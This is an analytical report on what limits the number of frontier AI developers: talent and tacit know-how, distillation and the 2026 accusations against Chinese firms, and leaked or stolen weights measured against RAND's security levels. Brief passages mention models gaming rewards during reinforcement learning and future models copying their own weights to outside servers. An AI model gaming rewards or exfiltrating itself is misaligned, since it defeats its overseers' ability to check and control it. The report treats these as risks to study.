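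The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb expected its design to be easy once they had the uranium and plutonium. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, partly because tasks that had looked simple, such as shaping the explosives, were hard in practice. That year the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that Soviet scientists still had to redo the calculations and experiments. They took four years to build their copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

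Missing know-how doesn't fully explain these delays, since both countries also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium. The Livermore laboratory in California didn't have to do that, and its staff had access to Los Alamos's documents, yet their first two bombs, in 1953, largely failed. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new design, so this isn't a clean test of copying either. MacKenzie also acknowledges that the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which is evidence against know-how being a major limit.

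In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, the historian Michael Dennis argued that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He also pointed out that know-how can be built into equipment. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine that does it.

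### The unwritten part of a training run

Some of the know-how in AI training concerns recovering from failures. Meta reported that its Llama 3 run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software can restart a run from the last saved copy of the model. Knowing what to do when the model's error rate suddenly jumps is harder. Engineers can wait for it to recover, go back to an earlier copy and skip some of the data, or change the settings, and they may not discover a wrong choice until days later. At $2 per chip-hour, a wasted day would cost about $100,000 on the 2,048 chips used for DeepSeek-V3 and $4.8 million on 100,000 chips.

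Developers also have to choose the training data, including which web pages to discard and how much code to mix with prose. They test their choices on small models, but some results don't hold at a hundred times the scale, and only people who have trained large models have seen which ones fail. During reinforcement learning, a model may find ways to earn rewards without doing the task. Someone has to notice this and adjust the rewards or the tasks without spoiling what the model has already learned.

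Much of this know-how is secret rather than tacit. A company could write down its data mixture, for example, but chooses not to publish it. Secrets can spread through a single leaked document, whereas a rival that wants a tacit skill has to hire people who have it or develop it from scratch.

### How many people have it

Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, using the contributors that developers list for their models.

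| Model | Developer | Listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 168 |

The lists add up to 2,708, and the researchers raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little detail. They think the group critical to frontier development is much smaller, probably in the hundreds. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model.

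Luan's figure of 150 people is hard to reconcile with the number of developers. If 13 organizations can train models above 10^25 FLOP, each would have about a dozen of these people. Either a dozen is enough, the estimate is too low, or developers can reach that level without anyone Luan would trust. His figure is more plausible for the five American companies with the most chips, which would have about 30 each. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a much higher estimate. He thought companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful" of people, but that many thousands could make the key discoveries (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*).

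Pay suggests that companies believe the smaller estimates. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and the New York Times reported that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Gulf Times' *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent* attributes the bidding to a belief that a very small number of researchers can determine whether a model succeeds.

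But high pay is weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks, because it also reflects how much computing each researcher directs. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so someone who made that computing 2 per cent more productive would have been worth $100 million that year. A company with a tenth of the budget would gain only $10 million from the same person. Newcomers therefore can't outbid the leaders for the best-known researchers, but they may not need them.

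### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the clearest example of a well-funded run that disappointed. Meta announced the model in April 2025, while still training it, and claimed that it beat several leading models on science and mathematics tests. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released it. Epoch AI estimates that Behemoth took about 16 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. Meta had also credited far more people on Llama 3 than DeepSeek did on V3.

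SemiAnalysis blamed several technical decisions, including a change of data source partway through the run that left the team struggling to clean the new data. Meta hasn't confirmed this account. If it is right, Meta showed poor judgement about data at a scale it had not tried before, and that kind of judgement is hard to learn from documents. Meta had also lost experienced people. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the original Llama paper's 14 authors had left, several of them for Mistral. Meta's expensive hiring that summer was largely an attempt to replace the missing experience.

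Still, the episode shows only that money and staff don't guarantee a model at the frontier. Meta had successfully trained the largest version of Llama 3 a year earlier, so it could clearly train a strong model. Microsoft's case is more ambiguous. It had no model on Epoch AI's list even after taking on Inflection's team, but it may not have needed one because it already had access to OpenAI's models.

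### Small teams that caught up

DeepSeek is the best evidence against a strict talent limit, because it relied on people without experience at the leading American companies. In 2025, Zegart and Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Mistral and Moonshot depended more on experience gained abroad or at a competitor. Two of Mistral's three founders came from Meta and the third from Google DeepMind. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and did research at Google and Facebook.

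Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023. Mistral released a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP about 15 months later, when it had fewer than 100 employees. DeepSeek took roughly a year and a half to release V3, and Moonshot took a little over two years to release K2. These are the newcomers that succeeded. Others with similar money and people may have failed unnoticed, so the typical delay is probably longer.

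MacKenzie gives three reasons not to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge in weapons design, and each has a parallel in AI. First, earlier programmes show newcomers how hard the task is. Similarly, rivals can use DeepSeek's published GPU-hours to set a realistic compute budget. Second, skills can come from neighbouring fields, as bomb-makers can draw on civilian nuclear power. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had already run large groups of GPUs for trading. Third, there may be a simpler way to get a crude but workable result, which in AI means post-training a model that someone else has published.

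Published recipes also put some tacit knowledge in writing. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of its OPT-175B run, in which hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the data, code and training logs of its OLMo models as well as the weights. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced its main effect, a model learning on its own to check its answers, on a small model and a number puzzle for about $30. That is far from reproducing R1, but it shows how quickly others can use a published method. Recipes help less at the frontier, because the leading closed developers publish little about their newest models and logbooks don't cover problems that no one has encountered yet.

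When published methods aren't enough, newcomers can hire people who have the know-how. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often couldn't build one from the Berkeley group's papers. Dennis describes how Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist in Washington, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work. AI companies do the same. This is easy in California, where courts generally won't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees can also leave to start a competitor, as Mira Murati did after leaving her post as OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2024.

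Skilled people also move between countries. BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) reports that the United States gained a net 32,000 AI workers over three years, a group it distinguishes from the much smaller number of top researchers. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that the number of graduates in AI-related subjects was growing faster in China than in the United States, though the United States still produced a larger share of the top researchers. It also found that American demand for these graduates appeared to be growing faster than the supply. The United States may therefore remain short of skilled people even as China trains enough to staff more developers.

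### AI agents as a substitute for staff

AI systems could weaken this limit by doing the work of the missing staff. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI claimed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

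These figures come from companies that sell the systems, and the share of code an AI writes doesn't measure its share of the skill. An engineer who decides what to build and lets Claude write it still supplies the judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested coding and judgement separately. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and GPU time for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

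The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Yet the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When automated reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

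The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Both companies have since released stronger models. More importantly here, Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known measure. Agents are much better at improving a known measure, and have already beaten human experts at tasks such as speeding up the training of small models.

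Catching up consists largely of such tasks, because a follower can aim for scores that other models have reached and start from published methods. Agents should therefore help followers more than leaders, who have to choose untried directions. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a newcomer could run its own agents even if the leading companies refused to serve it. Barnett warns that AI able to automate research would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective. A limit that depends on the scarcity of skilled researchers would weaken in the same way.

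### Where the limit binds

A shortage of experienced people probably helps keep the number of frontier developers small, but its effect is hard to separate from that of computing power because the same companies have most of both. Comparisons between models suggest that computing power matters more. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 with a tiny fraction of the training compute, so it is hard to argue that DeepSeek lacks skill.

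The need for skilled people and unwritten know-how mostly delays developers trying to match capabilities that others have already reached. A team with some experienced members seems to need one to two and a half years, and a government or company starting without any would probably need longer. Better recipes and agents should shorten both times. The forecast of 17 to 22 developers above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 does not need to be lower because of this delay, since it extrapolates from the actual rate of entry, which already reflects how hard it was for newcomers to find skilled people.

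## Distillation as a way around compute counts

A team that lacks experience or computing power can also use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student benefits from the teacher's training run, but the compute for that run counts only towards the teacher's total. A developer's model can therefore be more capable than its own training compute suggests, and a list based on compute may leave that developer out.

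### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean of Google made distillation widely known in 2015. They trained a small network to match the probability that a larger one gave to every possible answer, instead of only its top choice. If the larger network gives a picture a high probability of being a 7 and a lower probability of being a 1, the small network learns something about both digits. In one test, they removed every 3 from the small network's training pictures. After they adjusted one setting, it still recognized 98.6 per cent of the 3s it was tested on.

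Customers of a closed model usually see only text, and how much a student model can learn depends on what that text contains. From finished answers it learns style, format and some facts, but not how the teacher worked out the answers. A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before it answers, also shows the student when to split up a problem, check a step or start again. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the grades then act as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student can then find solutions the teacher never wrote, because the teacher only has to recognize a good one.

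Distillation requires a capable student model. A few thousand or even a few million examples can improve the skills of a model that already has broad knowledge, but they can't supply that knowledge. The developer must first pre-train or download a base model, and then needs its own compute to train that model further.

### How much transfers

Early experiments made distillation look better than it was. In March 2023 Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's smallest Llama model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, which cost less than $500 to generate. In the researchers' own blind comparisons, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model won 89.

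Two months later Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley explained why such results were misleading. They trained models of several sizes to imitate ChatGPT, using varying amounts of data. The imitations learned to sound like ChatGPT, and human raters thought they were competitive with it, but tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. Using a larger base model helped more than adding examples.

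When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, including reasoning traces. For comparison, it trained a separate copy of one of them, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen, with extensive reinforcement learning and no teacher model.

| Model | Competition mathematics (%) | Graduate-level science (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
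| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's outputs | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's outputs | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32B student did much better with a teacher than without one, though it still trailed R1 on every test. The smallest student, with the same teacher, scored only 9 points above random guessing on the four-option multiple-choice science questions.

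Distillation can work with very little data if the base model is good. Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere trained a Qwen 32B model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. The model's score on a set of 30 competition problems rose from 27 to 57 per cent, above the 45 per cent of OpenAI's o1-preview. On graduate-level science questions, it rose from 49 to 60 per cent, well short of o1-preview's 73.

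In another 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues at Berkeley trained a similar model on 17,000 traces, then repeated the training with altered traces. Traces that ended in wrong answers lowered the model's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, while shuffling or deleting the steps lowered it much more. This suggests that the student learned a method of reasoning, which it applied to knowledge it already had. That would explain why the gains were larger in mathematics than in science, where a model needs more facts.

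Distillation can also replace part of pre-training. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared it with ordinary training for models of up to about 13 billion parameters. When a teacher model already existed, distillation produced a better student for the same compute, but only up to a threshold that rose with the student's size. Their students were also trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which companies selling access to a model don't normally provide.

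Controlled evidence is scarcer for the largest models. A controlled test would involve training the same large model twice, once with a teacher's outputs and once without. None of the accused Chinese companies has published such a test. Even the White House memo that condemned the practice in April 2026 claimed only that distilled products appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International's summary.

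### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs without permission.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it sought |
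|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use and computer use, and later Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic attributed the accounts with "high confidence", partly because details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It described this evidence but didn't publish the records. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had publicly responded when its article appeared.

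OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on what OpenAI and other American developers had built (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. Neither DeepSeek nor its parent, High-Flyer, immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, The News reports.

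In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

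The advisory is the most detailed public accusation, but parts of its case are weak. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but one of the twelve, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they don't say so. They also list gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, among the models Moonshot distilled. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. The scale shows that the companies valued the data, but not how much it improved their models.

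China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models (The National Law Review, *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, 2026). The complaint of a double standard has some basis, since Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output in training (Moon, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, 2026). The six accused companies didn't immediately respond (Shepard, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026).

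DeepSeek had given a fuller answer in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper. It told the reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had learned from web pages that might contain AI-written text. That denial covers only R1's reasoning and doesn't address Anthropic's later claims about Claude.

Chinese researchers have acknowledged some use of American models' outputs in their own papers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built 10,750 training examples from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 and used them to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using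 GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a similar way. These documents do not confirm the allegations about fraudulent accounts, for which the only public evidence is still the accusers' word.

### Government action and technical defences

The American response so far has been mostly warnings and proposals. In the April memo, the White House promised to share information with companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would have the government publish a list of offenders and would authorize sanctions against them. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) objects that the bill's definition of the offence relies too heavily on companies' terms of service. An October bill would ask NIST, a federal standards agency,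 to work out a definition with industry, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the US government had not put any of the accused companies on the Entity List for distillation. The list restricts exports to the firms on it. American officials raised the issue of distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

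Companies can act sooner by limiting the outputs available to train a student model. OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its models since o1 in 2024 and shows users a summary. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning, and include software that detects attempts to extract it and restrictions on accounts that keep trying. Anthropic says fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests trigger the detector. It has also given up significant revenue from the traffic it blocked, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

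Anthropic describes its evidence as early, and no outsider has published a check of it. Even if the figures are right, the defences protect only one company's models. Developers can still train a student model using finished answers, other companies' models or published weights.

### How much Chinese developers owe to distillation

A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have closed much of the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, as does Anthropic, which argues that distillation strengthens the case for the export controls it supports.

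If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, nearly 500 times as many. The 32 billion tokens could not have replaced pre-training, but they could matter a great deal in post-training, given what Muennighoff and colleagues achieved with 1,000 examples. The real total may be much larger, since Anthropic's February count covers only Claude and only three companies. By October Anthropic had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from suspect networks, although some of that traffic was unrelated to distillation.

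The timing supports the same conclusion for Kimi K3. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Five weeks was long enough to use Fable's outputs in post-training, but probably too short to also pre-train a model of K3's size on them.

Independent work also shows that a developer can build a reasoning model without a teacher model. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work had convinced him that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance. DeepSeek's Qwen experiment is consistent with this, because a teacher made the most difference for a small model.

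The strengths of Chinese models don't show clearly how much distillation helped. Chinese models are closest to the best American ones in coding, one of the skills Anthropic says the distillers wanted. But coding also suits reinforcement learning without a teacher model, because a program either passes its tests or fails. In spring 2026 Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, conceded that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any particular developer. The advisory has since added detail about which models the companies used, but it doesn't measure the effect of distillation.

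Distillation most likely speeds up post-training and helps with selected skills, while developers largely build the base models themselves. The October defences could help test this. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models stay close to the frontier, those trained after the defences should fall further behind, at least until their developers find other models to distil from.

### Which developers a compute count leaves out

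Three of the six companies in the agencies' advisory, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, are already among the 13 developers estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP in late 2026. DeepSeek falls just short of that line on current estimates, and MiniMax and StepFun aren't on the list. TechInformed reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ranked among the top 15 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in February 2026. Adding DeepSeek, MiniMax and StepFun would raise the count to 16, or to 18 if Xiaomi and Meituan also qualify. Part of that modest correction would be due to efficient training instead of distillation.

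Regulators couldn't fix the omission by adding the compute that the teacher used to write the examples. A model with as many activated parameters as K3 would need about 7 × 10^21 FLOP to write 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 10^25 threshold. Even if Claude were ten times larger, the writing would use under 1 per cent of the threshold. The student's advantage comes from the teacher's original training run, and no rule could sensibly count that run towards every model that learned from it.

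Dependence on a teacher also limits how far distillation can widen the pool of frontier developers. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that the older outputs quickly lost value. A student can't start until the teacher is available, so rivals can't distill a company's best model if it is kept for internal use or a few vetted customers. Students usually trail their teachers, though a developer can push one further with its own reinforcement learning or combine the strengths of several teachers. A teacher that refuses to discuss weapons gives a student few direct answers about them, but the student can still gain general coding and reasoning skills, which have dangerous uses.

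A shared limit on releases is hard to maintain because selling access to a model already gives away some of its capability. Even if every leading developer kept its weights private, a weaker developer could train a student model on their outputs and publish one that came close on some skills. The closed companies' defences would then no longer help, because anyone could download the student and train on its full reasoning and probabilities. Just Security cites a study of the Chinese industry that describes a mild form of this, in which capabilities extracted by a few laboratories reach others through published weights and methods. The first published student could therefore help developers who had never used the original model, as long as they had a good base model and the compute to post-train it.

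## Stolen and leaked weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the whole model, while distillation copies only some of its skills. A thief doesn't have to pay for a training run or hire anyone who knows how to manage one, so a count of potential releasers based on compute, chips or talent can miss them.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, lists only two things that a thief needs to use stolen weights: the computing power to run the model and its architecture (how its layers fit together), which the thief might work out from the weights. Neither is a serious obstacle. One terabyte of weights would fill the memory of about 13 H100s, and a working system needs somewhat more. Renting 13 H100s would cost $26 an hour at the rate DeepSeek assumed, whereas a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $170 million.

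Having a model's weights isn't enough to know how to train the next one, though the weights reveal some of the techniques behind them. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined the theft of training techniques. They consider techniques harder to protect than weights because techniques exist in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation.

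### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, and offered the weights to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a file that let anyone download them. This was the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and 4chan users soon claimed to be running it on their own machines. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who presumably had approved access or got the files from someone who did.

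The leak didn't make Meta more cautious. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research practices, and in July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2. The leak therefore gave the public access a few months early to a model that OpenAI's GPT-4 surpassed within two weeks.

The second leak was of a Mistral model. In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day, The Decoder reports. In most early tests by users it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few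 customers. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help a company recognize its own model but can't stop people from downloading it.

RAND counts at least one of these models, and arguably both, among the most capable of their time. Meta and Mistral had each already shared its model's weights with outsiders, and in both cases one of those recipients apparently leaked them, without a break-in.

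### The public record since 2024

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes the closest case, a March 2026 leak at Anthropic. A default setting in the company's publishing system made uploaded files public, exposing nearly 3,000 internal documents. They included draft announcements of an unreleased model, but not the model itself. The American agencies' September advisory, summarized in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), concerned distillation, which doesn't require stealing weights.

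This record is good evidence about leaks to the public, because thousands of people would notice a leading closed model on a download site. It is much weaker evidence about secret theft. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know about never become public.

Companies don't always disclose break-ins. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company had told its employees but not the public. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury.

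### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways an attacker could try to obtain a model's weights. They range from cracking passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. The experts rated how likely five types of attacker were to succeed with each method against a company with only basic security. Eight were probably feasible only for state-level attackers.

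RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each type of attacker, and listed the measures a company would need at each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Tracking of every copy of the weights, outside security reviews |
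| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tighter limits on access, software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority | Storage with no connection to outside networks, eight layers |

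SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A commercial model has to be available online, and RAND didn't believe standard products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

Hardware limits on outgoing data could slow the theft of weights, especially for large models. Copying one terabyte over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the copy would take more than 11 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be very useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and disruptive. A thief can also move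 less data by taking a less precise copy. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed version of this kind and still performed well.

The levels are based on expert opinion, not tests of real defences. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about defending against states. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

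### How secure developers say they are

Most companies describe their security in general terms. Many have published frontier safety policies that promise particular safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that these safeguards can include better protection of the weights, and that nobody has really tested how well the policies work.

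Some developers specify which attackers their security should stop. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its security to a standard meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard was not meant to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, so it was roughly comparable to RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy used RAND's levels directly, recommending about SL2 for models that could significantly help someone make biological weapons and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

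Independent estimates are rough. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4. She stressed that no company says this publicly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues more cautiously say that most developers might already have the lower-level measures. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a post in the newsletter multipliercg, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt, while security teams try not to slow down development.

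Governments have mostly set security requirements rather than confirming that any developer is secure. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, so outsiders can compare companies' promises but can't check whether they are kept.

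### Who would publish

The attackers best able to steal frontier weights often have little reason to publish them. A state that stole a frontier model would want the advantage for itself. Publishing the weights would share that advantage with every rival and expose the theft, and the victim would probably then find and fix the weakness in its security. Industrial spies have similar reasons not to publish. A state might still publish the weights to destroy a competitor's business, or pass them to one of its own companies, which could modify the model and release it as its own work.

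Criminals fall somewhere in between. Ransomware gangs already threaten to publish stolen files if the victim doesn't pay, and a gang that stole weights could do the same. Terrorists would probably keep the model and use it.

Insiders and activists are the most likely to publish the weights. An employee may believe that everyone should have the technology, or hold a grudge against the company. Mensch's description of the Mistral leaker suggests simple enthusiasm for a good model.

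RAND lists disgruntled employees and criminal gangs among the attackers SL3 should stop. A developer that mainly wants to keep its weights from being published could therefore get most of the benefit from reaching SL3, which is much cheaper than SL5. According to the estimate in the FAR.AI talk, most developers hadn't fully reached SL3, so their weakest protection may be against the people most likely to publish the weights.

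A state that steals weights in secret still adds to the risk of publication, because it then has to protect them from its own insiders and other thieves. Intelligence agencies have failed to keep similar secrets before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. A month later, attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries by RAND's count. WikiLeaks published CIA hacking tools the same year, and a court later convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking them.

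Barnett points out that if a thief shares weights with only a limited group, authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further. But it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy. He also considers future models that could leak without a human thief by copying their own weights to new servers.

### Why a cautious developer still adds risk

A developer that never intends to publish its weights can still cause a release if they are stolen or leaked. Deciding not to use a dangerous model doesn't remove this risk. Barnett explains that ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves many earlier versions, and that nobody has a reliable way to prove to outsiders that all the copies are gone.

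There can also be more holders of the weights than developers. Developers that rent computing, such as Anthropic, run their models in other companies' data centres. When another organization runs a model on its own premises, RAND treats that as a separate environment to protect. Under its approach, extra copies with weaker protection can undo good security elsewhere.

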